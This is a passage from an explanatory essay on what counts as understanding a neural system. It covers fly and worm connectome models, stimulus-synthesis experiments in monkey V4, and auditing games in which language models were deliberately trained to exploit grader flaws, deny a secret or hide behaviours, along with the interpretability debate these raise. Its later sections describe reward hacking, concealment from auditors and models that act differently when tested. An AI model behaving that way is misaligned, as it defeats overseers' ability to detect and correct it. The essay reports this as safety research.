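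Haspel and colleagues also describe what would count as success. A group of, say, 1,000 simulated worms, each slightly different, should react to any stimulation as a group of real worms would. The simulated worms should crawl, turn, feed and lay eggs in a simulated world. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning at first because learning takes longer than the recordings they have in mind.

For some neuroscientists, they note, understanding a nervous system simply means being able to simulate it. They themselves treat a working simulation as a first step, after which researchers could experiment on it to find out what each part contributes. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of this quality for the MOS 6502 chip and still had all of the explaining to do. (Kording is also one of the researchers behind the worm proposal.)

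A perfect simulation brings back the copy objection, because anyone who can run it can predict what the worm will do, even without understanding the worm. But the practical test can partly separate people who only have the simulation from people who understand the worm, if it limits the number of runs. Suppose the task is to stop the worm from turning left by silencing three neurons. There are about 4.5 million sets of three, and someone with only the simulation might have to try a large share of them. Someone who knew how the worm turns could start with the few sets that are likely to work.

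*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as a brain and "emulation" for one that also has the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary doesn't mention. Haspel and colleagues want an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field has no standard way to judge one, and that tests should include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference as well as predictions of activity.

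### Predictions from the fly's wiring

The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a very simple model built from this connectome. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting value. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The model has only one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, and its other settings come from earlier work.

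The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

Of the 164 predictions they could check by experiment, 91% were correct. Most of these came from a single screen, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved:

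| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always answering "no movement" would have been right about 92, or 87%. The model made 9 fewer errors than the 14 this baseline makes, which is 64% on the coverage formula. It predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of these were among the 14 that move the proboscis. Picking 11 types at random would find one or two. Shiu and colleagues recognise that the screen was mostly easy negatives, and report 84% accuracy when the screen is excluded.

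Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In a circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same target with 103 and 78 synapses. From these counts alone we might expect both groups to activate it, but the model correctly predicted that only the first would. A possible explanation from the model, which nobody has tested yet, is that the second group also excites three other neurons that inhibit the target.

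The model's wrong predictions were also informative. Activating a neuron called Phantom moves the proboscis, even though Phantom inhibits its targets. It may do this by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would free that neuron's targets to fire. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until stimulated, so there is no activity to inhibit. The model also failed for Usnea, a neuron that probably works through neuropeptides.

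### The same approach in a simulated body

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of model, with the settings Shiu and colleagues used, to a newer map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. The researchers chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known and wrote down the criteria for success before each test. A pathway counted as a success only if it also failed in a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners.

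Seven of the 15 met every criterion. The researchers could often explain why the others didn't. Every pathway they tested that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's input carried a signal at some level of stimulation. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump supplies only 0.5% of the synapses onto a motor neuron for jumping, and the model's signal stopped there. In a real fly, the two cells also have an electrical connection, which the map leaves out. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through.

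The researchers then connected the network to a simulated body and let it walk through arenas with walls and odour sources. It reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% for the network with shuffled partners and about 7% for a random walk at the same speed. When they replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%.

Despite this score, the walking fly differed from a real fly in some ways. A neuron called DNa02 turns a real fly towards the side on which it is active. In the model, it drove the legs on that side harder, which met the criterion for success but turns the simulated body away from that side. At first, any odour also activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, the neurons that store memories of odours, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. The researchers had to reduce one class of connections to 15% of their original strength to get a realistic figure.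 A model can therefore do well at finding odours even if it doesn't turn the way a real fly does.

### Does the wiring deserve the credit?

Comparing a model that has the real wiring with one that has shuffled wiring can overstate how much the wiring explains. A wiring map leaves out some settings that a model needs, such as how easily each type of neuron fires, and modellers often adjust them until the model with the real wiring works. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows how this tuning can favour the real wiring.

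Suppose two settings are equally plausible. With the first, the real wiring scores 90% and the shuffled wiring 60%, and with the second, the scores are reversed. Neither wiring is better overall. But a modeller who keeps only settings where the real wiring works will discard the second, and the real wiring will seem 30 points better.

Liu tested several claims about fly circuits in three ways. The first used settings chosen to suit the real wiring, the second tuned each wiring separately, and the third also tuned each separately but allowed only settings that agree with independent measurements. Some claims held in all three tests, including the claim that a fly model learns better if reward and punishment have separate dopamine signals, as they do in the real wiring. But the real connections from the Kenyon cells did 9 percentage points better than a shuffled version in the first two tests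 and 9 points worse in the third.

The result depended on which subtypes of Kenyon cell were active. Imaging suggests that one subtype makes up about 44% of the active cells, and at that share the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Real flies learn well, so something other than the wiring must be wrong with the model, and we can infer little about the fly from comparing the two wirings.

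Liu points out that Shiu's and Minnick's teams didn't vary such settings to check whether their results held. Their shuffled networks might have done better with settings chosen for them, but this wouldn't affect the predictions that experiments on real flies confirmed.

Even with the right wiring and good performance, a model can have the wrong mechanism. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained sets of 50 networks based on the wiring of the fly's visual system. As Liu describes, two groups of these networks did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, but one type of motion-detecting neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups. Recording that neuron in a fly could show which group is wrong. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges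 the Gap* (2026), theoretical work suggests that recordings from a small subset of neurons can often resolve what remains uncertain from the wiring alone.

### Images designed to drive neurons

A model can also help people control activity in a brain. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network to control neurons in V4, part of the visual cortex, in monkeys. They first fitted the network to the neurons' responses to natural images, as in the studies of mouse V1. Then they chose a recording site, started with a random image and had a program repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the response the network predicted. Many of the resulting images looked like abstract textures. When the monkeys saw them, many sites responded more strongly than they had to any of the natural images.

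The researchers also tried to design images that would activate one site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low. This is harder because neighbouring sites often respond to the same part of the image. They had some success, but their control was far from perfect.

Using a network to find images that make a neuron respond strongly is a stricter test than predicting the neuron's responses to more photographs. A program that searches for the highest predicted response tends to find the images where the network overestimates most. Suppose a network is accurate for 999 images in 1,000 but wildly overestimates the response to the other one. Its average score would barely drop, but the search would pick that image, and the neuron would respond much less strongly than predicted.

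But the researchers didn't need to understand the neurons or the network, because the program only had to calculate how each pixel affected the prediction, which it can do for any network of this kind. The experiment also changed only what the monkeys saw, not the connections in their brains, so a network with the wrong internal steps could have passed the test. Han and colleagues used an artificial network in place of the brain and found that the best predictor sometimes has the wrong design. The monkey experiment is strong evidence that the network had captured what V4 neurons respond to, but much weaker evidence about how the brain produces those responses.

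### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can hide an objective in an artificial network and test whether others can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade models' answers during training, and to avoid admitting this. They asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

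This auditing game has a checkable answer, which is rare in research on large models. But the successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and clever prompts. Because they had the data as well as the model's weights, we can't tell how much they gained from seeing inside the model. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. A better comparison would give every team the training data and only half of them the weights.

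Newer studies have compared the methods more directly, and methods that use a model's internals haven't had a clear advantage. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. In most cases, the best way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the game to 56 models with hidden behaviours and uses an AI agent as the auditor. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only send prompts to the model. Some tools that had worked well when researchers tested them separately didn't help the agent.

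Researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the models in these games, usually with a short period of extra training. A behaviour that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find by prompting, or might leave different traces inside the model.

### Practical or complete understanding

Results like these have divided interpretability researchers. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method that fits a weighted sum of a model's activations to labelled examples. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first and judge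 their work by progress on the task. The team had come to doubt that anyone would completely reverse engineer a large model.

Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field. Another is ambitious interpretability, which still aims at complete understanding.

The pragmatic approach lets researchers discover that they are wrong. A list of labelled features can look impressive for years if nobody tries to use it. But if a method was supposed to help with a task and a simple probe does better, everyone can see that the method failed.

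The practical test's score can change, though, even when understanding does not. Suppose a detector based on labelled features catches 90% of harmful requests and the best method without labels catches 80%, so the features achieve half of the possible improvement. If someone then builds a probe that catches 92%, and it becomes the new baseline, the features' score drops to −25%, although researchers understand the model exactly as well as before. The score measures how useful an explanation is compared with the other tools available, which is what an engineer needs to know when choosing between them.

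Success on chosen tasks is also weak evidence about the rest of a system. In Shiu and colleagues' model, even the strongest stimulation of the sugar neurons activated only 455 of 127,400 neurons, so correct predictions about feeding leave most of the brain untested. If researchers instead drew 100 tasks at random from a long list and succeeded at all of them, they could be fairly confident of succeeding at 97% or more of the list. But nobody has a list of everything a fly or a language model can do, and a dangerous behaviour may well be in the remaining 3%.

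People can also control things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they cause unconsciousness, and developers change a language model's behaviour by training it on new examples without looking inside it. Conversely, astronomers understand eclipses but can't prevent them. Control is therefore better evidence of understanding when someone used an explanation to choose what to change and succeeded in few attempts than when they tried many changes and kept the one that worked.

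Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's features, defended the ambitious approach in late 2025. He argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that it was too early to give up on full understanding. The usual analogy is with debugging a program. A programmer who knows only that the program crashes on certain inputs can block those inputs, but one who has found the mistake can also fix the cases nobody has reported.

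This matters most for a model that behaves well when someone is testing it and differently otherwise. Barez and colleagues think that safety methods based on behaviour alone are not robust to this kind of deception, but they say it is unclear whether current methods for looking inside models are good enough to deal with it. Practical tasks can't easily settle the question, because someone has to know the right answer to score them. If an auditor finds no hidden objective in a new model, she can't tell from that result whether she understood the model correctly or missed something.
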